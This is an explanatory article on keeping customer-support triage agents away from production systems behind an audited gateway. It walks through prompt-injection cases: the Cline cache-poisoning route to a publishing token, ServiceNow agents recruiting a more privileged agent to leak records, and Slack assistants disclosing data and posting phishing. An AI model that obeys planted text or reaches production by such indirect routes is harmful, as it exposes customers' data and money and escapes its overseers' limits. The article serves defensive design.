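# Customer-facing AI triage agents without production access: the single audited gateway

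## What a triage agent does and what it is kept away from

Companies with many customers receive more messages than their staff can answer in order of arrival, so someone has to work out what each message is about, how urgent it is and who should deal with it. A triage agent is a language-model system that does this sorting, collects the facts needed to decide the case, and drafts a reply. The messages it reads come from outside the company, and anyone with access to the contact form can send one.

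Companies usually connect such an agent to their own systems to make it useful. Okta's *AI Agents in the Enterprise*, a 2026 white paper from a seller of identity software, lists the usual connections as customer records, order databases, payment platforms and communication logs, and a single agent may serve hundreds of customers at the same time. An alternative is to give the agent no credentials for any live system and route every read and every request for action through one audited interface, the gateway, which checks each call before anything happens. Whether the agent can still do its job depends on what access the job needs, which is less than Okta's list suggests.

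### Five tasks on one ticket

A broadband customer writes that the company has charged her £38 twice and that her connection keeps dropping. The agent classifies her message, sets its priority, routes it to a team, gathers facts and drafts a reply.

A good category lets support staff see at once what kind of problem they have and what to do about it. *RAILS* (2026), a method for clustering support tickets, uses a prompt that specifies labels of three to eight words at that level of detail, such as "Refund for Damaged Item" rather than "Order Issues". The prompt also requires exactly one label per ticket. That is sensible for counting tickets, but this customer has a billing complaint and a line fault in one message, so a working triage agent would need to split her ticket or attach two labels. The opening message is also not always enough to determine the category. The bank's agent in *Helping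 Customers in Distress* (2026) asks the customer targeted questions over several turns, summarises the key facts and files the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. For this customer, it might be enough to ask whether both payments have left her account or one is still pending.

Some mistakes about priority are more harmful than others. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) scores a predicted priority out of 100, giving 80 for a miss by one level and 50 for a miss by two. It then adds up to ten points if the mistake was safe, or subtracts up to ten if it was dangerous, meaning that an urgent ticket was under-rated. A one-level miss can therefore score as high as 90 or as low as 70. Losing 30 points is a mild penalty if the customer who keeps losing her connection also relies on it for a medical alarm, and a broadband company might reasonably set a steeper one.

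Routing means naming the team that should take the case. On the broadband ticket, billing gets the double charge and network support gets the dropped connection. *TeleDoCTR* (2026), a system for telecommunications tickets, uses a fine-tuned model that reads the ticket and generates the name of the responsible team as text. Given a further prompt, the model also generates the symptoms, possible root causes and possible resolutions.

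The agent's earlier tasks need little beyond the message and some lists. Gathering facts requires information from the live systems, but not much. Lorikeet's *Securely Integrating an AI Support Agent* (2026), a guide from a supplier of support agents, recommends giving the agent statuses and decisions instead of records. For example, the agent can be told that a customer is eligible for a refund, and for how much, without the internal fraud score behind the decision. The guide's test for any field is whether the company would be content to see it in a support transcript.

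| Task | What the agent needs to read | What it needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | The message and the list of categories | The label on the ticket |
| Prioritise | The message and the rules on urgency | The priority on the ticket |
| Route | The label and the list of teams | The queue that holds the ticket |
| Gather facts | The status of her two charges and of her line | The notes on the ticket |
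| Draft a reply | The message, the facts, the refund and fault policies | An unsent draft |

Every change in the right-hand column is a change to the ticket. The agent still submits these changes to the gateway as requests, though simple rules can accept them without human review. The refund and the repair are outside triage, and the agent only proposes them.

For this customer, the agent may read her message and the earlier correspondence on the ticket, the date, amount and status of each £38 charge, and a short summary of how often her line has dropped this week and whether engineers know of a fault in her area. It may propose a refund of £38, a line test or an engineer's visit, and draft a reply explaining what the company has found. It may not open the billing ledger, the payment processor, the network management system or her router settings, and it cannot reverse a charge or restart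 a line.

### The security terms, applied to her ticket

*Production* means the live systems and data that customers depend on. Here that is the ledger, the payment processor and the equipment that runs her line. A test copy of the ledger, filled with invented customers, is not production.

A *credential* is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of authority. The billing system will issue a refund to her account, or to anyone's, for any program that presents the right key. Credentials also tend to allow more than the task requires. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent assigned to summarise one engineering project with a credential that can read many. The system that holds the projects accepts every one of those reads as valid. Similarly, a key that lets an agent read this customer's two charges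 may well let it read everyone else's.

*Prompt injection* is text in the material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the problem may never be completely fixed. Databases once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a database command. Engineers solved it by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text. A language model has no such separation, because it takes in one run of text and predicts what comes next. On the broadband ticket, a sentence in the customer's message, or in somebody else's email that she has pasted into it, may be addressed to the model instead of the support staff, and the model may act on it.

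A *confused deputy* is a program that has some authority and is induced to use it by someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing information. A triage agent with the power to refund is in the compiler's position, because the customer cannot pay herself £38 but can write to an agent that can. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises limiting the damage a confused model can do, since nobody can promise to prevent the confusion.

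The terms for the remedy come from two design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Least privilege* means that every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires. For this ticket, the agent needs access only to two charges and the state of one line. *Complete mediation* means that every access to every object must be checked for authority. If the agent could open a shared folder into which somebody exports the ledger each night, the company would have broken that principle, however strict the gateway.

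Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted systems that remember the result of an earlier check and reuse it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, illustrates this risk with an invented scenario. A company gives a support-ticket triage agent broad access at start-up and adds a scheduling component from another supplier. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on its old authorisations, and the attacker reaches account-management functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

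### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

When an agent can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send information to the outside world, a stranger's text can direct it to fetch something private and send it where the stranger can collect it. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The attack fails if any one of the three is missing, but triage requires them all, because the agent sees account details, reads customers' messages and sends replies. A link or an image that loads from an outside address can also carry data out. Millstone and colleagues point out that a leak does not require an attacker, since an agent may take in a secret during an ordinary lookup and repeat it in an ordinary message.

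Willison's combination concerns data theft, but a support desk must also worry about wrongful refunds, which require only a stranger's text and the power to act on it, with no private data or outgoing message. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) covers both dangers with one principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. David C relays a simpler rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model working on someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. The broadband customer may see her own charges, ask for a refund and report a fault, but she may not issue the refund herself. The agent's limits in this ticket are nearly the same.

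### The agent proposes, the gateway decides

The agent submits typed requests, such as a refund of £38 against a particular charge, but cannot carry them out. The gateway permits each request, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide. It controls reads in the same way, trimming each answer before it reaches the agent. A separate executor, which contains no language model, carries out accepted requests using a credential that the agent never holds. An audit record covers the calls, decisions, approvals and effects, and the agent cannot alter it. Millstone and colleagues describe a boundary of this kind, with the credential behind it and the rules outside the model's reach. They treat the agent as untrusted whether a bad call comes from an attack, a model error or ordinary overreach, so the boundary does not have to identify the cause. The company instead has to trust the gateway's software,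 the code that translates each call into typed terms, and whoever writes the rules.

People often mistake weaker measures for the same protection, and the most common is to put limits in the prompt, such as "do not reveal another customer's data" or "do not promise a refund without approval." The same model reads the customer's text and has to obey these rules, so a prompt injection that takes control of the model also defeats the rules. In Millstone and colleagues' trials, agents with six data-handling rules in the prompt still let protected data through or completed a forbidden change in 57.6% of runs. Prompt rules are useful for setting tone and reducing pointless requests to the gateway, but they cannot guarantee that the agent stays within its limits.

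Another is a filter on what goes into the model and what comes out, which suppliers often sell as an "LLM gateway". PolicyLayer's *What is an AI Gateway?* separates products that handle prompts and responses, and manage model keys, spending limits, caching and usage logs, from those that control which tool is called, with which arguments and for which person. It calls the second kind an MCP gateway, after the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. But suppliers do not keep to this distinction. Tetrate wants "AI gateway" to cover both model calls and tool calls, so a buyer cannot tell from the name what a product controls. The buyer needs to know whether the product can inspect the refund request itself, including its amount and account, and stop it before it reaches billing.

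A filter that sees only text cannot do that, and it judges even text unreliably. David C notes that attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, and Willison considers a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by web security standards. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say a filter makes the attacker's work harder, because he must deceive two systems, but offers no guarantee. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* relays a security vendor's July 2026 complaint that such filters cannot observe an assistant's tool calls. The vendor based this claim on a retailer's assistant but did not name the retailer.

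A read-only account on the live database protects against only one of the three kinds of security violation that Saltzer and Schroeder identified, unauthorised modification. The other two are unauthorised release of information and denial of use. The agent can still read every record the account can reach and put another customer's details into a reply, and a careless query can still slow the database for everyone. The agent also holds a production credential, which anyone who gains control of the agent can use.

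### The case for letting the agent finish the job

The customer wants her £38 back and a working connection. Sorting her ticket and drafting a courteous reply give her neither, and many suppliers and businesses want agents that resolve the whole request. Okta already includes processing returns and updating accounts in its description of what customer-service agents do. Lorikeet promises customers that its agent will fix the problem in the ticket, and says that an agent that can settle a card dispute or pay a refund must have access to the same systems as the company's engineers.

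Lorikeet proposes giving each tool a token that covers one operation and might expire after fifteen minutes. A large refund or an account closure would need a one-off permission for that customer and that action. Where a system's own permissions are too coarse, Lorikeet would have the agent send its request to the company's code, which does the work and returns only the fields the company has chosen. The agent then holds no credential to the underlying system, which is close to a gateway. The short-lived tokens offer less protection, because an agent with standing permission to make small refunds can be talked into making them repeatedly, and its token is valid for every one. Okta warns that refunds and closures of this sort take effect at once, with no confirmation step, so a misunderstanding can send money to the wrong person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies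 go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, read strictly, would rule out most work with customers' accounts.

A company that keeps its agent away from production can still return the £38 within seconds, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. If the billing records confirm a duplicate charge and the sum is small, a rule in the gateway can accept the proposal and the executor can pay it, with no person involved. But the company gives up improvisation. An agent with a fixed list of proposals has to pass a case that nobody foresaw to a colleague, even if an agent with wide access might have found a way through it. Some requests don't require the agent to act on the customer's behalf. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer-service chatbot that can only choose from a short list of actions, such as directing the customer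 to the settings page, where she uses her own authority to change her payment details.

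## Indirect routes from a triage agent to production

A triage agent with no production credentials can still have an indirect route to production. It may be able to write to a file that a more powerful program loads, or leave a comment containing instructions that a more powerful agent follows. A list of the triage agent's own permissions will not reveal such routes. The best-documented case comes from Cline, an open-source coding assistant whose triage agent handled bug reports from users. In this case, production means the channels Cline used to publish new versions to those users.

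### The Cline incident

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where users report faults by opening "issues". On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to read and respond to each new issue. The agent ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary machines. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and it could run commands on its machine.

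Cline's developers had limited the agent's direct access. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, describes a workflow that could read the code and edit issues but not change the code. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), by the security researcher who found the flaw, identifies only one secret the agent could reach directly, the key to Anthropic's model. The tokens for publishing new versions of Cline belonged to another workflow.

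That other workflow built and published a test version every night. To save time, it loaded some of its components from a cache, a store of files from earlier runs. GitHub gave every workflow on the project's main branch access to the same cache, even those that didn't need it. The triage agent's machine could therefore write files that the nightly workflow would later load and run with access to the publishing tokens.

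Cline's nightly tokens gave the same publishing access as its production tokens. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one identity. On npm, the registry for its command-line tool, a token covers a package, and Cline used one package for both kinds of release. Cline later told Khan that its production release process required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a nightly token could publish without going through that process.

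Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach Cline, and published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline had removed the triage workflow and begun replacing its tokens. Rizwan writes that staff deleted the wrong npm token. npm's management page showed no active tokens when they checked, but it did not list the exposed one. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan forwarded the message, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

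At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. Cline marked the release as deprecated at 11:30 a.m., about eight hours later, according to its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). Anyone who installed the release also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent they had not asked for. The advisory rates the severity as low, but the intruder could have used the same token to publish a harmful version just as easily.

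### What is established about the entry point

The route is well established. Khan and Rizwan describe the same connections, and Khan tested the first one in a copy of the project, where the agent followed his planted instructions on every attempt. It is also established that the npm token had been exposed and was still valid on 17 February, and that somebody outside Cline used it.

The explanation of how that person got the token is an inference. Khan noticed that several nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February had failed in a way he recognised from his own publicly available testing tool. This suggests that somebody had tampered with the cache before he published anything. He calls the triage workflow "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Cline's advisory states that a token was compromised without explaining how. The post-mortem describes what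 an attacker could have done through the triage agent and reports that a third party used the token.

Later accounts differ in how firmly they say that the intruder exploited the triage workflow. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says this "reportedly" happened, while *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), from Snyk, a security company that has a partnership with Cline, states it as fact. Snyk is probably right, because any GitHub user could start the agent and the suspicious failures occurred in the workflow that held the tokens. But none of these accounts connects a particular issue to the tampered cache. This doubt matters little to a company planning its own triage agent, because Cline has confirmed that the route was open for seven weeks.

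Other projects have exposed agents the way Cline did. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, scanned 13,392 workflows that use AI-assisted components and confirmed 496 cases in which an outsider's text could steer the agent or a later step. Of the 1,033 components they examined, only 21 offered an explicit control over who may call them. Even excluding the 301 components that used no language model, the share is under 3%. The study excluded cache tampering, so it counts places where an attacker could get in but doesn't measure how many of them lead to a release.

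### Finding the routes with a graph

Cline's developers needed a diagram of how the permissions connected, because they could have checked each one separately and found it defensible. A directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges), is enough for this. The nodes are the agent, the machines, stores, workflows and accounts around it, and the production systems. An edge from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can write to the second, run code in it, or obtain one of its credentials.

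The search starts with a set containing only the agent. It adds every node that an edge from the set points to, and repeats this until no new nodes appear. If the set then contains a production system, the agent has a route to it.

A gateway gives the agent one legitimate path to production, through accepted proposals, so the company should delete the gateway from the graph before searching for other paths. If the agent can then no longer reach anything in production, every path runs through the gateway. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation expressed as a property of the graph. The search should treat the gateway's rules, its code and the executor's credential as production systems, because an agent that can edit the rules could make the gateway accept its proposals.

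Cline had no gateway, and its graph is a single chain:

| Edge | Kind | What would have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user → triage agent | Can write to | Letting only project members start the agent |
| Triage agent → its machine | Can run code in | Giving the agent no command tool |
| Its machine → shared cache | Can write to | Read-only access to the cache |
| Shared cache → nightly workflow | Can run code in | Building each release without the cache |
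| Nightly workflow → publishing identity | Can obtain a credential of | Publishing without stored tokens |
| Publishing identity → production releases | Can write to | A separate identity for nightly releases |

Four of these changes would have left the agent with no route to production: taking away its command tool, making the cache read-only, building releases without the cache, and using a separate identity for nightly releases. Letting only project members start the agent would have kept outsiders from using the route without removing it. It would also have defeated the purpose of triaging the public's reports, and a support desk can't restrict its agent to insiders. Taking away the command tool is easy and worth doing, but it leaves the cache open to every other workflow. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* describes a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a set of web-development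 libraries, in which the intruder entered through a workflow that handled code submitted by outsiders and reached the release workflow through the same kind of shared cache.

A separate identity for nightly releases would have protected production, but not people who installed the nightly version. Publishing without stored tokens is the weakest of the six measures. An intruder would have no stored token to steal and use two weeks later, but code inside the nightly workflow could still publish during a run.

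If Cline could have removed only one edge, the best choice was the one from the shared cache to the nightly workflow. Without it, the build would have been slower, but nobody who wrote to the cache could have reached the tokens, whichever workflow they came through. Cline removed this edge on 9 February. GitHub later removed the preceding edge for its customers. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced on 26 June that workflows outsiders can trigger may no longer write to the main branch's cache. It does not name the event that started Cline's agent, but that event appears to meet both of the stated conditions.

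Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors shows the value of separation. It had its own code repository and publishing credentials, and Rizwan reports that the flaw never exposed them.

### How far to trust the graph

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a more formal version of this method. It draws an edge from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can communicate. Communication counts in both directions, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the answer. An agent's effective autonomy then includes whatever any agent it can reach is allowed to do. Parisel presents this as a screening tool, so a path in the graph indicates exposure but does not prove that an attack would work.

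Parisel also drops edges that fall below a threshold, which is a mistake for a triage agent. He measures the distance between two resources by where their branches meet in a tree of the company's systems. The distance is 1/2 if they meet only at the root, 1/8 if they meet one level down and 1/32 if they meet two levels down, multiplied by a factor of between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. He keeps an edge between two agents if the greatest distance between anything the first writes and anything the second reads reaches a threshold that the company sets. If the agents communicate directly, he uses the greatest distance between any of their actions instead. Among other options, he suggests setting the threshold to the smallest distance that crosses a boundary such as the one between finance and engineering, which is at least 1/2 if departments sit directly below the root.

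Cline's triage agent and nightly workflow shared a repository. If that repository sits two levels down and contains everything the agent wrote and the workflow read, the distance between them is at most 1/16, and the graph omits the edge that mattered most. Parisel leaves such close-range contact to local controls. A company with a triage agent would do better to set the threshold to zero, which keeps every edge, and to include ordinary automation such as the nightly workflow alongside the agents.

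Keeping every edge produces some false alarms. *AgentLens* (2026) tries to reduce them by recording known weaknesses and guardrails on its graph and using both when searching for paths from outside entry points to critical operations. This should help a company decide which paths to examine first, but a guardrail that is only a sentence in the prompt is a poor reason to delete an edge.

Omitting an edge is the worse error, and relying on permission lists makes it more likely. SafeDep points out that a workflow marked read-only could still write to GitHub's shared cache because the cache sat outside the permission system. Credentials also turn up in unexpected places. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a case reported in April 2026 in which Google had deliberately withheld a token from one of its own issue-triage agents, but an earlier step left a copy on the same machine.

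An agent's output can be an edge even when the agent has no tools. Wang and colleagues distinguish cases in which an outsider's text steers the agent itself from cases in which a later script acts on what the agent has written. A support desk can easily create the second kind. Suppose the broadband company lets its triage agent set the label on a ticket, and another team later builds a workflow that credits £10 to every account with a ticket labelled "confirmed outage". The agent's permissions have not changed and the label still looks harmless, but a customer who can persuade the agent to apply that label can now obtain £10 without any payment request passing through the gateway. To prevent this, the company has to route the credit through the gateway as a proposal or have the workflow check the network's own record of outages.

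### Delegation to more powerful agents

Some platforms connect agents to each other by default. ServiceNow sells help-desk software, and its Now Assist agents can find one another and hand over tasks. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November on tests in which Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents, one that categorised incident tickets and another that could read, create and update records.

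Costello also created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and had that user put instructions in a ticket's description. When an administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents gave a user the administrator role and sent records out by email.

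Two features of the platform made this possible. Agents deployed to the same channel automatically joined the same team and could discover each other by default. They also ran with the privileges of the person who started the task, in this case an administrator, regardless of who had written the text. David C relays the opposite rule of thumb, which ties the model's privileges to those of the text's author.

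ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. It revised its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but the feature was still on by default in early 2026, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. The reply is fair in one respect, since customers buy the feature to hand tasks to specialist agents. It also means that no patch is coming, so each customer has to close this route itself. AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring such agents, recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring a person to approve each use of a powerful tool. For a triage agent, the separate team matters more, because supervision depends on somebody noticing one odd request among many.

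Agents can also trigger each other without a feature built for that purpose. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) examines a public triage agent in one of Google's code repositories that could do little more than label and comment. The agent commented from an account with collaborator status, and a second, more powerful agent in the repository took instructions from collaborators' comments. A stranger who could influence the first agent's comment could therefore trigger the second agent. Google declined to pay a reward, saying that a maintainer would still have had to merge any malicious change, but it did harden the repository. The merge requirement was a real barrier, but Lisichkin replies that the second agent could have left false reviews and approvals for the maintainer to rely on.

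### Shared service accounts

A service account is an account that belongs to a program. When several agents use the same one, each can do whatever the account can do, and other systems cannot tell them apart. On the graph, each agent has an edge to the account, and the account has edges to everything it can open.

Beede, in *Confused Deputies in Slack*, reports a month-long exercise in which a Life360 team attacked two of the assistants its staff used in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The assistants acted through service accounts with excessive privileges, when they should have been limited to what the person asking was allowed to do. In threads with several participants, one assistant disclosed other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Access to GitHub continued after the user had explicitly disconnected it. The team also got an assistant to disclose part of a service account's credentials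 and to post a phishing message to the whole staff. The exercise shows that such failures happen in working systems, but with only two assistants it is too small to show how common they are.

For the broadband company, the most likely version of this mistake is a single "support integration" account that writes ticket notes for both the triage agent and the billing team's software. A billing workflow that trusts notes from that account will also trust the agent's notes, so each program needs its own account. Credential brokers, which keep the secret from the agent, do not help if the account behind the secret is too broad.

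### Tests for indirect routes

A graph of the system can go out of date soon after it is drawn. In the weekend after Lisichkin first found the route between Google's agents, the same repository gained a new pair of automated workflows, and the public one could again trigger the privileged one. The platform can also change. Khan notes that a new GitHub policy on clearing old cache entries made caches much easier to tamper with in November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent. The tests below therefore need repeating whenever the company changes the agent, a neighbouring workflow or an account, and whenever a supplier changes its defaults.

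Tests for indirect routes should run against a disposable copy of the real system, because a simulation contains only the connections its author thought of. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by creating temporary repositories and running the actual workflows in them, so the tests include the platform's real handling of credentials and permissions.

The first test is an inventory of shared storage. The company lists every place the agent or its machine can write to, including caches, attachments, queues and ticket fields, and every program that reads from each. It then writes a harmless marker to each place and looks for it in the more powerful programs. Any program where the marker turns up is connected to the agent, even if the documentation does not mention the connection. Scanners can automate part of this work. For example, GitHub supplies a query for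 its CodeQL code scanner that looks for paths from untrusted input to a shared cache, but such a query cannot find a kind of connection that nobody has yet described.

Outbound connections are easier to test. The agent's machine should be able to reach only the gateway and the model. To check this, a tester tries to connect from that machine to an outside address the company owns, and then to the billing ledger. Both attempts should fail and be logged. GitHub has a technical preview that logs outgoing traffic from workflows, and it plans to add blocking later. Blocking connections makes it harder to bring in hostile code or send secrets out, but it would not have removed the route through Cline's cache, because the cache was part of the platform the agent ran on.

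A company can detect whether anyone is already using a route by planting decoy credentials, which grant no access and raise an alarm when somebody tries them. The company puts one on the agent's machine and one beside the real credentials in each neighbouring workflow, then tries each decoy itself to confirm that the alarm works. At Cline, two weeks passed between the last suspicious nightly run and the unauthorised release. A decoy among the publishing tokens might have given warning in that time if the intruder had tried it.

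Real credentials need a similar check. After every replacement, the tester presents the old credential and confirms that the system refuses it. Cline now requires this because it learned that a management page can show no active tokens while one still works. Life360's finding about GitHub access is a reason to run the same check whenever someone disconnects an account.

In the last test, which covers publishing identities, a tester tries to publish to production with the credential for nightly or test releases. The attempt should fail. Since May 2026, npm has also offered staged publishing, which lets an automated job submit a new version but withholds it from users until a person approves it with a second authentication factor. A support desk also publishes help-centre articles and bulk emails to customers. If the account that posts drafts to the test site can also post to the live one,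 anyone who gains access to that account can address every customer in the company's name.

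## How the gateway decides on each call

Once a company has closed the indirect routes, the gateway's decisions determine what the triage agent can reach. To check the broadband customer's complaint, the agent has to find the two charges, so it requests up to 50 invoices for £38. Because £38 is the monthly price of a popular package, an unrestricted search would also return other customers' invoices. The gateway must return only this customer's invoices, however badly the agent words its request.

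Millstone and colleagues call their model of such a gateway Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, where "out-of-band" means outside the AI model's reasoning. For every call, the platform attaches the agent's identity, a connector translates the call into typed terms, and the policies determine whether it may proceed. If the call is allowed, the gateway narrows the request, sends it to the billing system, and returns a trimmed answer to the agent.

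### Identity and translation

The platform that runs the agent has to attach the agent's identity to each call, because the gateway uses it to choose which rules apply. In this model, an agent with no policy of its own gets everything the data owner's rules allow, so an agent would gain access if it could leave out its identity. The broadband company would be safer refusing every call from an agent without a registered policy, although the model does not require this.

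The customer's identity needs the same treatment. She logged in before opening the ticket, so the platform can attach her customer number to every call the agent makes about it. If the agent supplied the number, a sentence in her message might change it. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, applies a similar rule to facts in general, using tool results and what the user has said but never the model's own claims. A support desk needs a stricter rule because the user may be an impostor. Her message can establish that she wants a refund, but not that she holds the account.

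The connector is code written for one back-end system. It turns the agent's call into a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a set of arguments, and policies can govern only what the connector names. If the billing system has an operation that the connector does not cover, the gateway must refuse it, which is safe but prevents some work. An operation that the connector covers incompletely is more dangerous. Suppose the ticketing system emails the customer whenever somebody marks a note as public. If the connector translates both public and internal notes as "add a note", the agent can send replies to customers under a rule the company wrote for internal notes.

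The connector also has to translate the tools' answers, which is harder when a tool doesn't declare the structure of its output. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, of which only 234 did so. For the rest, a company must either change the server or write its own description and keep it up to date. The model uses lists of fields to keep, because a list of fields to remove would let through any new ones, such as bank details that the billing team later adds to its invoices.

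A supplier can also change a tool without notice. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes that the gateway store a fingerprint of each tool's description and schema, and quarantine any server whose fingerprint changes. This catches changes to the description or schema, but not a server that changes its behavior while leaving both the same.

### Deny, defer or permit

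The gateway decides each call in a context κ = (*A*, *a*, *o*, *x*, *h*), where *A* is the agent, *a* the action, *o* the resource, *x* the complete arguments and *h* the trusted facts from outside the call. On this ticket, *h* would include the customer number. The gateway then looks for matching rules in the owner policy *S*, which the billing team writes for its own data, and in the agent policy *P*, which applies only to the triage agent.

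The gateway denies every call by default. A matching rule in the owner policy can make a call eligible, and rules in either policy can then make the result stricter. A denial ends the exchange before anything reaches the billing system. A deferral holds the call until somebody outside the agent's reach decides on it, and the deferral becomes a denial if the deadline passes. A permit lets the call proceed. On the broadband ticket, the company might permit a search of the customer's invoices and defer a large refund. No owner rule mentions her router settings, so the gateway denies any call about them.

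Only the owner policy can grant access because different teams write the two policies. The billing team, which is responsible for the ledger, writes the owner policy. The support team writes the agent's policy and wants the agent to handle more tickets, so it will be tempted to widen access whenever a call fails. If both policies could grant access, the support team could restore what the billing team had withheld. The support team can still tighten the agent's policy without asking anyone, because the worst that can happen is that the agent stops working.

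Millstone and colleagues write the complete decision as a plan, Π = (*g*, ρ, η):

- *g* is the gate result: deny, defer or permit.
- ρ = (*q*′, *n*′, *w*′) is the shaped request, made up of the search condition, the largest number of records to return and any values to write.
- η = (φ, *F*′, μ) contains the response rules. φ is the test each record must pass, *F*′ is the list of fields to keep, and μ masks text inside those fields.

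A denied call has only a gate result. A deferred call also has a shaped request, but no response rules, because the back end has not returned a response yet.

### The request for 50 invoices

At each stage the gateway applies the strictest combination of what the agent asked for and what the two policies allow. It joins search conditions with "and", takes the smallest record limit, and keeps only the fields on both lists.

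| Stage | Agent's request | Owner policy | Agent policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | List invoices | Permit | No further restriction | Permit |
| Search condition | Amount is £38 | Customer is the verified one | Issued in the past year | All three conditions |
| Record limit | 50 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Fields | All | Number, date, amount, status, card digits, bank reference | Number, date, amount, status | Number, date, amount, status |

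The billing system finds thirteen invoices, made up of twelve monthly charges and a duplicate. The gateway counts them itself, in case the billing system ignored the limit, and checks that each one belongs to this customer. It removes fields only after that check, because the check uses the customer number, which the agent does not receive. In the model's notation, the agent's answer *E* is

*E* = Sanitize(Encode(μ(Project(Filter(*B*(ρ))))))

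which reads from the inside outwards. *B*(ρ) is the billing system's raw answer to the shaped request. Filter drops records, Project drops fields, and μ masks text. Encode puts the result into the format the agent expects. Sanitize cleans up what surrounds the records, such as totals, page markers and error messages, which might otherwise reveal how many invoices the gateway had held back.

The agent can now see that the company charged the customer twice this month. It has the invoice number it needs for a refund proposal, but the card digits and bank reference never entered its context, so nobody can get it to repeat them.

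Removing a field guarantees that its value is missing from that answer. Masking is less reliable because it searches free text for patterns such as card numbers and can miss one typed in an unusual way. If the agent can do without an engineer's notes, the gateway should remove them rather than mask them. With either method, an agent that can search on a hidden field could still infer something about its contents from the number of matches, so the triage agent should be able to search only on fields it may read. The owner's conditions can still use hidden fields.

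Shaping can also mislead the agent. If the limit were five and the billing system listed the oldest invoices first, neither of this month's charges would appear, and the agent might tell the customer that no duplicate exists. Millstone and colleagues warn that an agent can mistake a filtered view for a complete one, but also that disclosing the filtering may reveal that protected data exists. Here all the invoices are the customer's own, so the gateway should include a note that the list is incomplete, since the note would reveal no protected data.

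Updates need more care than searches. The gateway may drop a field from an update only if the back end keeps the stored value. If the ticketing system resets a missing priority to "normal", dropping the field would demote an urgent ticket, so the gateway must refuse the update. Under the model, the gateway may also lower a number where the schema marks lower values as stricter. This would not be sensible for refunds, since a customer who is owed £38 and receives £20 would complain again.

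*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) argues that a refusal can reveal something to the agent about what is protected, so Millstone and colleagues' gateway returns a generic failure without the reason.

### Searches that the gateway cannot narrow safely

Suppose the agent asks for invoices that are for £38 or still pending. The gateway needs to search for

(amount is £38 or status is pending) and customer is hers

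Many query languages apply "and" before "or". If the connector leaves out the brackets, the billing system will return her pending invoices and everybody's £38 invoices. The model therefore requires the gateway to refuse a search unless the connector can establish that the added condition applies to the whole search.

In Millstone and colleagues' experiments, the simulated back end mishandled the combined search in 116 trials, and in 65 of them it searched more widely than the gateway had asked. Leaving out all 116 did not change the direction of the results, but better rules would not have prevented the errors because the fault was in the back end. The gateway can guard against this by applying the customer condition again to each returned record. A company can also avoid most of the problem by not offering free-form searches, since a triage agent needs little more than an operation that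 lists one customer's invoices by date and amount.

### The tier-refinement result

Millstone and colleagues prove that the agent policy can never widen access:

Plan(κ; *S*, *P*) ⪯ Plan(κ; *S*, none)

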